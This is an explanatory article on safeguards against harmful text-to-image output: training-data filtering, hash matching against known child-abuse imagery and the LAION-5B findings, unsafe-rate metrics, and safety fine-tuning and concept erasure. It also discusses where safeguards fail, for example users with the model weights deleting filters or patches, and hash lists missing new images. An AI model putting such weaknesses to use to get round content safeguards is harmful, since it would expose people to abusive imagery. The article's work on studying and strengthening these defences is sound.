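# Data filtering, supervised fine-tuning and RLHF as safeguards against toxic image generation

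## How image models are trained and how their safety is tested

A text-to-image model is a machine-learning system that produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Well-known examples include Stable Diffusion, Midjourney, Flux and Qwen-Image. Developers train most of these models on more web images than anyone could check by hand, and some of those images are sexual, violent or hateful. The trained models can produce similar images, and some people use them to make illegal ones. Developers have four main ways to prevent this. They can remove the offending images before training, fine-tune the trained model on chosen examples, train it to score well on a reward learned from human preferences (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF), or leave the model unchanged and add filters that check prompts and generated images. Researchers disagree about which of these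 developers should rely on most, and the answer depends heavily on when each measure acts and who is trying to get past it.

### From caption to picture

Training starts with captioned images. Alibaba's *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) reports a collection of billions of image-caption pairs: about 55% objects, landscapes and other general scenes, 27% design and art, 13% people, and 5% artificially rendered text. Some captions are the titles, tags and descriptions that websites had attached to the images. A vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) wrote others, and the rest combine the two.

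Captions matter for safety because they link words to visual content, sometimes wrongly. *LlavaGuard* (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) audited ImageNet, an older collection of labelled photographs, and found a picture labelled "bath tub" that mainly showed nudity. A model trained on enough such pairs may produce nudity for a user who only wanted a picture of a bathroom.

Most current models have three parts. A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers that guide the image generator. An autoencoder compresses each image into a much smaller array of numbers and can expand it again. The generator is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step. Developers often take the text encoder from another project and freeze it, so that its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed while the generator trains. Filtering the generator's training images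 therefore has no effect on what the encoder learned from its own data. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2023) points out that the makers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 filtered the generator's data heavily but left the encoder as it was.

The generator learns from a simple exercise, which Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, put into its standard form. Take a training image $x_0$ (in practice, its compressed version). Pick a step number $t$ at random between 1 and $T$. Draw some random noise $\epsilon$, mix it into the image, and have the network $\epsilon_\theta$ guess the noise from the mixture. The loss, which training tries to make small, is the squared error of that guess, averaged over images, steps and draws of noise:

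$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{t,\,x_0,\,\epsilon}\left[\left\|\,\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta\!\left(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,\;t,\;c\right)\right\|^2\right]$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ sets the proportions of image and noise in the mixture. With the original settings and $T=1000$, the image's weight $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ falls from almost 1 at step 1 to less than 0.01 at step 1,000, where practically only noise remains. The symbol $c$ stands for the encoded caption, which Ho and colleagues did not use. Text-to-image models add it so that the network can use the words to help infer what lies under the noise. Flow models such as Stable Diffusion 3 train on a close variant of this task.

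This formula has no term for harm. Training lowers the error on a picture of a beating in the same way as on any other picture, so the model gets better at drawing whatever the dataset contains.

To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise, predicts the noise, subtracts a little of it, and repeats this for some tens of steps. The prompt steers the process through a method called classifier-free guidance. At each step the network makes one prediction with the prompt and one without, and the software combines them:

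$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t)+s\,\bigl[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t)\bigr]$$

Here $z_t$ is the partly generated image, and the difference in brackets is the direction in which the prompt shifts it. With $s=1$, the result is the prompted prediction. A larger $s$ strengthens the prompt's effect, and users typically choose a value up to 20. Schramowski and colleagues use the same arithmetic as a safeguard by adding a third prediction, for a list of unwanted concepts, and steering the image away from it without changing any weights.

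### The stages of training, and where each safeguard acts

The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical training order. Pretraining takes nearly all of the effort, with 700,000 steps on small images and 250,000 more at rising resolution. Before pretraining, the Qwen team ran its raw data through eight filters. Most checked for technical faults such as broken files and duplicates, and one was an NSFW ("not safe for work") filter. *Lens* (2026) describes a similar nine-step clean-up that left about 800 million images.

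Developers differ in what they use such a filter to remove. The filter for the first Qwen-Image covered sexual, violent and otherwise offensive material. The Stable Diffusion 3 paper, *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), lists sexual content as the only harmful category. The developers of the original Stable Diffusion kept even the images that the dataset's compilers had marked as possibly inappropriate.

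Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. The model trains further on a smaller set of chosen examples, usually with the same kind of loss. In Qwen-Image-2.0 this took about 10,000 steps, roughly 1% of the total so far. Developers can use this stage for safety by pairing risky prompts with harmless pictures. Concept erasure, which also belongs here, fine-tunes or edits the weights so that the model no longer draws a named concept.

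Preference training then has the model generate its own pictures instead of reproducing given ones. A reward model scores the pictures, and training raises the average score. The Qwen team used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several pictures made for the same prompt. Kumar, Deria and colleagues (2026) explain in *SafeDiffusion-R1* that if the reward measures only how well a picture matches its prompt, an unsafe prompt gives the highest reward to an unsafe picture. The reward therefore needs a separate safety signal.

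Most image models use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and RLHF to improve quality rather than safety. Qwen-Image-2.0, for example, was fine-tuned to produce attractive pictures, and its rewards cover aesthetics, prompt matching, portraits, following editing instructions, and visual consistency. The use of SFT and RLHF alone is therefore no evidence that a developer has built a safeguard.

Outer filters act at deployment, the last stage. An outer filter is a classifier or rule that checks prompts, uploads or finished images without changing the model's weights. Stable Diffusion's published code, for example, includes an image classifier that withholds pictures after the model has made them.

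### Three kinds of user

How much a safeguard is worth depends on who faces it.

The ordinary user does not want a forbidden picture but may get one by accident, as in the bathroom case. The prompt-only adversary does want one, but reaches the model through a website or app, can only write adversarial prompts or upload pictures, and must get past every outer filter the operator runs. The weight-holder has a copy of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run privately and change. This person can run the model without its outer filters and can also train it further, for instance with a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that changes the model's behaviour and takes little compute to train.

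Anyone who has a model's weights can delete its external filters, so only safeguards built into the weights can still work. *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) concludes from this that training-time measures are more durable than filters for open-weight releases. This reasoning does not address whether those safeguards would survive further training.

### What "toxic" covers

There is no agreed list of what makes an image unsafe. One of the more careful lists is a policy by Helff and colleagues, which has nine categories and states what an image may and must not show in each.

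| Category | Forbidden | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Hate, humiliation, harassment | Demeaning people for race, religion, gender, disability and similar traits | Teaching about discrimination; history |
| Violence, harm, cruelty | People planning or committing violence | Educational and historical material |
| Sexual content | Sexually explicit images | Sex education; ordinary affection |
| Nudity | Explicit nudity | Art without explicit nudity; teaching about the body |
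| Criminal planning | People planning or committing crimes | Crime prevention |
| Weapons or substance abuse | Illegal weapons that promote violence; illegal drug use; promotion of alcohol or tobacco | Weapons in a lawful, safe setting; facts about drugs |
| Self-harm | Encouraging or romanticising it | Statistics; sources of help |
| Animal cruelty | Explicit cruelty, or encouragement of it | General information |
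| Disasters or emergencies | The dead and injured; exploitation of suffering | Respectful news coverage |

This policy is fairly strict. In one of the team's worked examples, a person holding a bottle of alcohol counts as a violation, though such images are common in advertising.

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is illegal to make or possess, even for most testers. Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means sexual or nude images of a real person made or shared without their consent. An NCII image may look just like a lawful nude, because the difference is who the person is and whether they agreed, and a classifier cannot determine consent from pixels. Friedrich and colleagues state that they did not, and legally could not, train or test on illegal material. They also note that a developer who targets only illegal content can meet its own policy and still look unsafe under a broader list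 of categories. As a result, researchers have much less direct evidence about the most serious categories than about adult nudity, which they have measured many times.

### Measuring an unsafe rate

The usual measure is the unsafe rate, the share of generated images that a judge labels unsafe. (A judge here is nearly always another piece of software.) Friedrich and colleagues write it as

$$q_G(\theta;\pi)=\Pr_{t\sim\pi,\;y\sim f_\theta(\cdot\mid t)}\bigl[G(y)=1\bigr]$$

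The formula gives the probability that the judge $G$ flags an image $y$ that the model $f_\theta$ generates from a prompt $t$ drawn from a prompt set $\pi$. The corresponding measure for training data is the contamination rate, which is the share of training images that a stated classifier labels unsafe.

The most common prompt set is I2P, "inappropriate image prompts", from Schramowski and colleagues. They searched a public gallery of Stable Diffusion pictures for 26 keywords covering seven themes (hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity) and collected the prompts behind up to 250 of the closest matches for each keyword. Removing duplicates left 4,703 prompts. An automated scorer rated only 1.5% of these as toxic text, so a filter that looks for bad words would miss nearly all of them. The people who wrote the prompts were generally not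 trying to get around a safeguard, so a good I2P score is decent evidence about accidental toxic images but weak evidence about a prompt-only adversary.

Studies commonly use three kinds of methods to judge whether an image is unsafe. One is NudeNet, a detector that draws boxes around body parts and gives each a confidence score. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) counts an image as unsafe if NudeNet finds any of five exposed body parts with a confidence of at least 0.2, whereas Schramowski and colleagues used a narrower list of body parts. Others, including Kumar and colleagues, report the total number of detections, which can include several from one image. NudeNet results from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

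Q16 is broader and is named after question 16 of a standard questionnaire about datasets, which concerns content that might offend, insult, threaten or cause anxiety. It also raises false alarms. Schramowski and colleagues, who combined it with NudeNet, put the pair's false-positive rate at about 9%, the same as their best result, so a score below 9% on their test is hard to distinguish from zero.

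A vision-language judge such as LlavaGuard takes a written policy along with the image and returns a rating, a category and a reason. An operator can change the policy, for example to permit cannabis where it is legal, and the ratings change accordingly. On 824 test images, the larger LlavaGuard model reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe images) of 90.8%. Q16 reached 69.7%, and two plain NSFW classifiers reached about 50%, no better than chance, because they rated almost everything except nudity as safe. LlavaGuard's developers built the test around their own policy, which surely helped the model. Human raters agreed with 88% of its ratings, which is fairer evidence of its accuracy.

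The same model can get very different unsafe rates depending on the prompt set and the judge, as an invented example shows. Suppose a strict judge flags the model's pictures for 1% of ordinary prompts and 30% of risky ones. A tester with 900 ordinary and 100 risky prompts counts 9 + 30 = 39 flagged pictures in 1,000 and reports an unsafe rate of 3.9%. Another tester, with 100 ordinary and 900 risky prompts, counts 1 + 270 = 271 and reports 27.1%. A colleague runs a nudity detector over the second tester's 1,000 pictures, finds nudity in 80, and reports 8%.

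A model's overall score depends on the mix of safe and unsafe prompts and on which judge rates the images. One model in Friedrich and colleagues' study scored 1.2% on safe prompts and 18.3% on unsafe ones. Because nine-tenths of the prompts were unsafe, its overall score was 16.6%; with an even split, it would have been just under 10%. The same model's images scored between 9.2% and 19.3%, depending on which of four judges rated them.

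Contamination rates vary even more. The four judges flagged between 1.2% and 12.8% of the study's 7.94 million synthetic training images, but only 0.9% to 3.4% of 1.5 million web photographs from *MONET* (2026), an open dataset. LlamaGuard-3 Vision produced the highest figure both times, although it had caught under 1% of the unsafe images in Helff and colleagues' test. The most likely explanation is that the two teams instructed it differently. All four judges still ranked the main models in the 2026 study in the same order. Comparisons within one study are therefore much more reliable than percentages carried from one paper to another.

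Testers report image quality alongside the unsafe rate, because a model that answered every prompt with a grey square would have an unsafe rate of zero. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the overall statistics of generated images with those of real photographs, and lower scores are better. CLIPScore measures how closely an image matches its prompt, using a separate network that places images and text in a common space. GenEval tests composition by checking whether the image contains the right objects in the right number, colours and positions. Testers usually compute FID on captions of everyday photographs, so a model could lose the ability to draw anatomical illustrations or battlefields with little change in its FID.

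## The case for filtering the training data

Supporters of filtering the training data argue that a model is safest if it never learned the unwanted content. In 2022, when OpenAI explained how it had prepared the training data for its image model DALL·E 2, it argued that fine-tuning a model to add material the filter should have kept is much easier than making a trained model forget material the filter missed.

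The argument matters most for open-weight models. A company that runs its own service can improve its outer filters soon after someone gets past them, but a developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Black Forest Labs, the company behind the Flux models, describes this problem in *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) and lists data filtering first among its countermeasures. However, if a developer can easily teach a filtered model something new, so can anyone else who has the weights.

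Filtering should also help ordinary users, since OpenAI expected that an unfiltered DALL·E 2 would sometimes produce graphic images in response to innocent prompts.

Filtering also prevents some copying, because a model cannot copy a picture that was never in its training data. OpenAI ran an earlier model on 50,000 captions from its training set and found a few hundred outputs that duplicated the captioned picture. All of those pictures had many near-duplicates in the data. OpenAI then deleted near-duplicates, which made up almost a quarter of the dataset, trained a new model and found no copies in the same test. Nearly all the copied pictures were simple graphics, so the test is weak evidence about photographs. But copying does much more harm when the picture is a photograph of abuse, because every copy harms the person in it again.

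### How OpenAI filtered DALL·E 2

OpenAI trained DALL·E 2 on hundreds of millions of captioned images, filtered to remove graphic violence and sexual content. Its staff first wrote a specification of each category so that everyone labelling images would apply the same definition. They then gathered a few hundred positive and negative examples per category and trained an initial classifier.

A good classifier needs more than a few hundred labelled examples, but labelling images at random would waste effort because most images on the web are harmless and easy to classify. OpenAI instead used active learning, in which the developer picks the images the classifier is likely to learn most from and has people label them.

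To reduce false alarms, the team first set the classifier's threshold so low that it flagged nearly every unsafe image it could recognise, along with many harmless ones. People then labelled the flagged images, and the classifier learned from their corrections. Most of the images were harmless, so the labellers saw relatively little disturbing material. This procedure misses unsafe images that the classifier confidently rates as safe, because no one reviews them.

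The team trained hundreds of versions of the classifier, each on a different part of the labelled set, and tested each version on the rest. The tests revealed unsafe images that the classifier tended to miss. The team then searched the unlabelled data for similar images and sent these to the labellers too.

Finally, OpenAI ran the finished classifier over the whole dataset. It prioritized recall, the share of unsafe images that the filter catches, over precision, the share of caught images that are unsafe, reasoning that lost data can be added back. The filter removed roughly 5% of the dataset, and OpenAI acknowledges that most of the removed images did not violate its policy.

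That is expected when unsafe images are rare, even though it makes the filter sound bad. Suppose 1% of the images in an invented dataset of 100 million are unsafe. A cautious threshold gives the filter 99% recall and a false-positive rate of 4%, meaning that it wrongly flags 4% of the harmless images. A lenient threshold gives 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.5%.

| Invented example | Cautious threshold | Lenient threshold |
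|---|---|---|
| Unsafe images removed | 990,000 | 900,000 |
| Harmless images removed | 3,960,000 | 495,000 |
| All images removed | 4,950,000 | 1,395,000 |
| Unsafe images left | 10,000 | 100,000 |

Four out of five images deleted at the cautious threshold are harmless, even though the filter rarely misclassifies an image, because there are 99 harmless images for every unsafe one. Switching from the lenient threshold to the cautious one removes about 38 more harmless images for each additional unsafe one. That is a good trade if harmless images are plentiful and it is hard to make a model forget unsafe images after training.

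Even so, 10,000 unsafe images remain. Filtering has cut the contamination rate from 1% to about 0.01%, and whether that is low enough depends on how many examples a model needs to learn a subject. In *Position*, Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) treat it as an open question whether removing even 99.9% of the illegal images from a dataset would stop a model from learning to produce them. They note that the law prevents researchers from testing this directly. Controlled tests with harmless stand-ins suggest that quite small remainders can be enough.

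OpenAI tested its filter by training two copies of GLIDE, its earlier text-to-image model, with the same settings, one on the unfiltered data and one on the filtered data. This is a good design because any consistent difference between the copies must come from the data. The copy trained on filtered data generally produced less explicit and graphic content when testers asked for it. OpenAI did not publish how often each model produced unsafe images, so the size of the improvement is unknown. It did report that filtering had the side effect of changing how often the model drew men and women.

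The GLIDE researchers got a clearer result from a more drastic filter. They also trained a version of the model on data without any people and could not get it to draw a person at all, according to *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025). So filtering out an entire subject can remove a model's ability to draw it, at least in response to prompts. Few customers would want an image model that cannot draw people, so developers need to know how much less they can remove and still get the benefit.

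### Matching images against lists of known abuse

A developer generally cannot follow OpenAI's procedure for CSAM, because the first step would be to collect illegal examples. According to Kale and colleagues, who mainly summarise US law, reporting hotlines such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) in Britain may hold the material and train detectors on it. AI developers may not, apart from some narrow exceptions, but they can obtain hashes of it from the hotlines.

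A hash is a short code that software computes from an image file and uses to identify it. Once a hotline's analysts have confirmed that an image is illegal, they add its hash to a list. The developer hashes its training images and deletes any that match the list. No one at the company has to look at the material, and the list contains no pictures.

Hashes come in two main types. A cryptographic hash such as MD5 matches only identical files, because changing a single pixel produces a completely different code. A perceptual hash depends on what the picture looks like, so a resized or slightly edited copy will usually still match. Many platforms use PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service based on perceptual hashing.

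Matching gives very few false alarms, which is essential when the target is this rare. Suppose 1,000 of 5 billion images are illegal. The cautious classifier from the example above would catch 990 of them and also flag 200 million harmless images. A developer could perhaps do without the harmless images, but it could not ask a hotline to search all the flagged images for the 990 it ought to report.

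Matching against a list catches only images that someone has already found, reported and confirmed, so it misses new photographs even when their content would be obvious to a human.

Developers can use specialised classifiers to cover part of this gap. These classifiers estimate from an image's content how likely it is to be CSAM, even if no one has reported the image before. The developer then sends the highest-scoring images to a hotline for confirmation. Thorn, an American nonprofit that builds such tools, argues that ordinary adult-content filters cannot replace them. Thorn's *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025) explains that this material has features of its own, including poor production quality and attempts to hide its origin. It also notes that some exploitative images of children contain no nudity. A nudity detector would miss these images.

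Thorn has an interest in this argument because it sells detection software, but *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), also lists reliable detection in training data among the unresolved technical challenges. AISI published a safety protocol with Thorn in December 2025.

### What investigators found in LAION-5B

The best-known failure of data filtering involved LAION-5B, a public dataset that the German nonprofit LAION compiled in 2022. It contained 5.8 billion links to images, with their captions, and developers who wanted to train on it downloaded the images themselves. The first versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on parts of it.

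LAION had tried to keep illegal images out. David Thiel, then chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, told Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that LAION had used a machine-learning model to compare each image with a list of keywords. He said some keywords made sense, but others were legal terms that the model could not usefully match to images. Thiel thought that if LAION had worked with a child-safety organisation, it could have removed every known illegal image while assembling the dataset.

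In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) combined matching with classifiers to find what had slipped through. Thiel first took the links that LAION's own software had rated most likely unsafe and submitted them to PhotoDNA, which fetched each image and compared it with known material, so that no one at Stanford had to download it. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), which is legally allowed to view such images, checked the matches. Thiel then searched for entries that resembled the confirmed ones and ran the resulting hundreds of thousands of new candidates through PhotoDNA. A classifier from Thorn scored images that matched no list, and the highest-scoring ones also went to C3P. Finally, Thiel compared exact hashes in the dataset's metadata with a list from NCMEC.

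The search found 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. The confirmed images were about 0.000017% of the dataset. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reports that they came from many sources, including mainstream social media and popular adult video sites, so avoiding a few notorious websites would not have been enough.

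LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023, the month the report came out, and published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. To make it, LAION (2024) compared its stored hashes with 16.2 million hashes from the IWF and C3P and about 3,100 from Thiel. It removed 2,236 matching links, including the 1,008 that Stanford had reported.

Thiel and LAION disagree about how much illegal material the dataset contained. About 30% of the links that Thiel's team checked were dead, and developers who downloaded the images earlier may have trained on pictures that have since disappeared. Thiel told Hendrix that the true number was probably at least 30% higher than the search found, and his gut feeling was that it was two to five times as high. LAION calls 2,236 a strict upper bound and says that many of the matched links are probably dead.

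LAION's figure is an upper bound only for images that were on the lists. This limitation seems serious, judging by LAION's own numbers. The C3P and IWF hashes together produced at most 1,147 matches, so at least 1,089 of the 2,236 came only from Thiel's much shorter list. Some of those may be false alarms, since outside experts had not confirmed everything on it. But if even half are real, two of the world's largest hash lists lacked hundreds of illegal images that a wider mix of tools had found. This is compatible with LAION's finding that classifiers alone were too unreliable to guarantee a clean dataset. LAION advised anyone collecting images from the web to get hash lists from the hotlines.

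Cleaning a public dataset can expose what was removed, because anyone with the old and new versions can compare them. If LAION had removed only the illegal links, the comparison would have produced a list of them, so LAION removed tens of millions of other links at the same time. One version of Re-LAION-5B leaves out about 65 million entries that had both a very high "unsafe" score and suspicious keywords. The other leaves out about 176 million entries, including most adult content, which is still only 3% of the original dataset.

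None of this changed the models that developers had already trained. The Stanford group urged people who had built training sets from LAION-5B to delete them or have an intermediary clean them, Fortune (2023) reported. But Thiel thought most of the harm lay in the models, and there were probably thousands based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 alone. In a case study of Thorn's work, Partnership on AI (2024) reports that versions of that model were still the most popular means of producing AI-generated CSAM in offenders' online communities. For supporters of filtering, the strongest practical argument for doing it before training is that no one could replace the copies of the model, even though LAION could replace its dataset within a year.

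### Keeping children and adult sexual content apart

Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained on about a thousand illegal images and could produce new ones. Thiel's report concluded that the illegal training images probably had some influence, but that the model could also combine what it had learned about children with what it had learned about adult sexual activity. A developer who removed every illegal image from a dataset could therefore still end up with a model able to produce them by combining the two.

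Child-safety groups therefore advise developers to keep the two kinds of lawful image out of the same training set. Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), written with the nonprofit All Tech Is Human, asks developers of open-source models to make "best efforts" not to train on both. For models that make people look younger, it rules out adult sexual content entirely. Thorn expects a significant effect, because an offender would then have to supply the missing kind of image. The concern is well founded, since Kale and colleagues have confirmed with harmless stand-ins that diffusion models can combine features that never appeared together in their training images.

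The advice leaves open whether to remove the images of children or the sexual content. Creţu and colleagues argue that "a person under 18" is a narrower and clearer category than "sexually explicit conduct", which is hard to define and so hard to filter. But children are still hard to detect reliably. The best of more than 20 automatic methods they tested on captioned images found only 94% of the children, which would leave millions in a dataset of billions. The film-effects company Metaphysic, which separates the two kinds of image in its own data, told Portnoff and Simpson that its detector for sexual content is about 95% accurate and that its tools for estimating age generally do worse.

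Removing the adult content looks like the better choice for most developers. A model trained without pictures of children could not illustrate a family holiday or a school brochure, whereas many companies do not want their models to generate pornography anyway. Removing adult content also helps against NCII of adults, which someone can make by combining a real person's face with the model's ability to generate nudity, and no developer is going to remove all adult faces. A nudity filter has difficult cases too. Kale and colleagues mention medical images of children, which a filter may misclassify and a developer may have good reasons to keep.

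### What developers disclose

Black Forest Labs is a useful case because it publishes the weights of capable models and says more than most companies about how it makes them safe. It joined the IWF in March 2025, which gave it access to the hotline's tools (IWF, 2025). In the model card for its next major release, *FLUX.2-dev*, the company reports that it filtered the pretraining data for several categories of NSFW material and worked with the IWF to remove known CSAM. One reason it gives, which is also behind Thorn's advice, is that having less of this material in the data leaves a user with fewer lawful features to combine into an unlawful picture.

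The model card does not give the number of images removed, the recall of the classifiers or the threshold. It mentions only known CSAM, which suggests that the company matched images against lists. It does not state whether the company used a specialised classifier to detect new material.

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data on an official form. The form has a section on the removal of illegal content, with examples of measures a company might describe, including blacklists, keywords and classifiers. Companies do not have to reveal trade secrets, so the summaries may give little detail about filtering.

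That section of Black Forest Labs' *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) for FLUX 3, which reached the EU market in July 2026, contains one general sentence. The company states that it follows the law and best practice and removes illegal or harmful content by "preprocessing, deduplication and filtering". It refers readers to its *Responsible AI Development Policy*, which mentions the IWF and the company's own technology but gives no figures. A separate notice required by California, Black Forest Labs' *Training Data Disclosure* (2026), has a similar sentence. The EU summary gives more detail about the data's sources. FLUX 3 trained on more than a billion images, which came from public datasets, outside suppliers, the company's own users and its earlier models. The company did not crawl the web for them itself. Much of the filtering may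 therefore depend on what those suppliers did first.

Other companies disclose about as little. Portnoff and Simpson collected reports from eleven firms that had signed up to Thorn's principles, but Thorn did not audit the answers. Meta reported filtering all its research datasets for CSAM, except those that people had fully reviewed or that came from platforms with adequate safeguards. Mistral, which relies on Black Forest Labs for image generation, said it removes all nudity from its own training data but declined to say how well its classifiers perform. OpenAI, which had described its DALL·E 2 filter in detail three years earlier, said only that it takes steps to remove CSAM and other harmful content. Stability AI, which developed later Stable Diffusion models, says in its *Annual Integrity Transparency Report* that it uses NSFW classifiers and does not collect data from adult websites.

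Google answered that in 2025 it had found several instances of CSAM in datasets it was preparing for training, and had reported them to NCMEC. Its checks therefore caught some CSAM, and the problem continued after LAION-5B. Outsiders cannot measure how much such checks miss in a private dataset. Thiel could examine LAION-5B only because LAION had made it public, and suspected that other companies' models had the same problem to varying degrees.

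## The case for supervised fine-tuning

Supporters of safety fine-tuning argue that developers should correct the finished model, because retraining it on cleaner data is too expensive and only partly solves the problem. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska et al., 2023) cites Stable Diffusion 2.0, which took 150,000 GPU-hours to train on filtered data. Given the 4,703 I2P prompts, the model still produced 417 pictures showing exposed body parts, compared with 796 from the older Stable Diffusion 1.4.

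Those two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the filter's effect. But Friedrich and colleagues also found a limit to filtering in a controlled test. After they removed every training image that any of four judges had flagged, 13.6% of the images the model generated from their mostly unsafe prompts were still unsafe.

Fine-tuning is also faster, which matters because developers often discover a problem only after training. A new filter then requires a new training run, whereas fine-tuning may take a thousand steps. The results of filtering are also hard to predict. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023) note in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* that removing some unwanted content can expose other unwanted content.

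Fine-tuning also suits open-weight models, because the correction is in the weights. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* claims that even a user who has the weights cannot circumvent it. However, its experiments tested what images the edited model generated, not whether someone could train the concept back in. The correction also does little good if the original weights are already public, as they are for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

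None of this applies to fine-tuning for quality, which can make a model less safe. When Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned a model on entirely safe data, its unsafe rate rose by 8.7 percentage points, undoing some of the benefit of filtering. Training on safe captions and pictures does not teach a model how to handle an unsafe prompt. Fine-tuning for safety, which Black Forest Labs reports doing for FLUX.2, has to involve the unwanted prompts or concepts in some way.

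### Pairing unsafe prompts with safe pictures

The most direct method is to train the model to generate safe pictures from unsafe prompts. The simplest version uses the pretraining loss, with unsafe prompts as the captions for safe pictures.

A training example might pair a prompt describing a knife fight between two people in a kitchen with a picture of the same two people cooking there. After enough examples like this, the model generates a peaceful scene when given a violent prompt.

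The safe picture paired with an unsafe prompt should keep the harmless parts of that prompt. If the prompt described people fighting in a kitchen and the picture showed a beach, the model would learn to ignore the kitchen and the people as well as the fight. Meng, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Safety Tax*, therefore built pairs in which only the harmful part changes. They collected unsafe prompts from a public gallery and had a language model rewrite only the offending phrases. They then generated several pictures from each rewritten prompt, using the image model they wanted to protect so that the style would match. Automated detectors discarded any picture that was still unsafe, a vision-language model discarded those that had lost some of the harmless content, and human reviewers checked the rest.

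Meng and colleagues trained an added network, SafePatch, on these pairs and left the original model's weights unchanged. SafePatch adds a correction to the model's noise prediction at each step. They also trained it on ordinary captioned photographs to add nothing when a prompt is harmless. On I2P, it reduced Stable Diffusion 1.4's rate of unsafe images, as measured by the classifiers Q16 and NudeNet, from 27% to 7%. The classifiers' false alarms may account for much of the remaining 7%.

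Anyone with the model's weights could delete SafePatch, because it is a separate component. SafeGen, an earlier method that changes the weights themselves, reached 11% in the same comparison. It trains the model on explicit pictures and pixelated copies of them, so that unsafe prompts produce a mosaic (Hu, Jiang and Gong, 2025, *SafeText*). The mosaic shows users nothing harmful, but it also omits the harmless parts of their request.

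### Erasing a named concept

Concept erasure can work without any training pictures. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the method in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, needs only the concept's name. Its aim is to make a picture less likely the more strongly the original model associates it with the concept:

$$P_\theta(x)\;\propto\;\frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c\mid x)^{\eta}}$$

Here $\theta^*$ stands for the original weights, $\theta$ for the edited ones, $c$ for the concept and $x$ for an image. The number $\eta$ sets the strength of the erasure.

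A diffusion model does not calculate these probabilities, but its noise predictions show in which direction a noisy picture would become more probable. Bayes' rule makes $P(c\mid x)$ proportional to $P(x\mid c)/P(x)$. Taking logarithms turns that ratio into a difference, which corresponds to the model's prediction with the concept minus its prediction without it. ESD therefore trains the edited model towards this target:

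$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)\;\leftarrow\;\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t)-\eta\,\bigl[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,c,t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the same difference that classifier-free guidance uses to strengthen a prompt, but here it has a minus sign.

Suppose the original model's prediction is a single number, 0.2 without a prompt and 0.8 when the prompt names the concept. The concept makes a difference of 0.6, so the target is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 with $\eta=1$ and 0.2 − 1.8 = −1.6 with $\eta=3$.

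Guidance then enlarges the change. At a guidance scale of 7.5, the original model's combined prediction is 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.6 = 4.7. If the edited model's unprompted prediction is still 0.2, its combined prediction is 0.2 − 7.5 × 0.6 = −4.3, so prompting for the concept now steers the image away from it.

Training uses two copies of the model, one frozen and one adjustable. The adjustable copy partly generates a picture of the concept. The frozen copy makes its two predictions for that unfinished picture, with and without the concept. The software combines these into the target, then adjusts the other copy to bring its prediction closer to that target. The researchers ran 1,000 training steps, with one picture per step.

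The researchers also had to decide which weights to adjust. The encoded prompt enters the image generator through the cross-attention layers, so changing only those layers mostly affects prompts that name the concept. That suits removing an artist's style. But a model may generate nudity even when the prompt doesn't mention it, so for nudity they adjusted the other layers instead.

On the I2P prompts, the edited model produced 134 pictures with exposed body parts, 83% fewer than the original's 796. Strengthening the erasure by raising $\eta$ from 1 to 10 increased the reduction in nudity from 83% to 92%, but the loss of accuracy on pictures of ordinary objects grew from 7% to 34%.

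Some concepts were harder to erase than others. The team made ten models, each with one class of object erased, and tested whether a classifier could still recognise that object in the models' pictures. The classifier's average accuracy on the erased objects fell from 78.2% to 12.6%. For churches it fell only from 73.8% to 54.2%, because the model had often removed the crosses but left the building. A concept with many features may therefore still be recognisable after its most distinctive feature is removed.

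Erasure also carries over only partly to other descriptions of the same thing. The researchers erased five paraphrases of "Eiffel Tower", one at a time, and asked for the tower by name after each erasure. It appeared in an average of 38 out of 100 pictures, down from 79. They took this as evidence that ESD responds to meaning and not just to particular words, which seems right, but about half of the towers remained. *CRCE* (2025) criticises ESD for targeting a single concept without considering which related concepts should also be erased and which should be kept.

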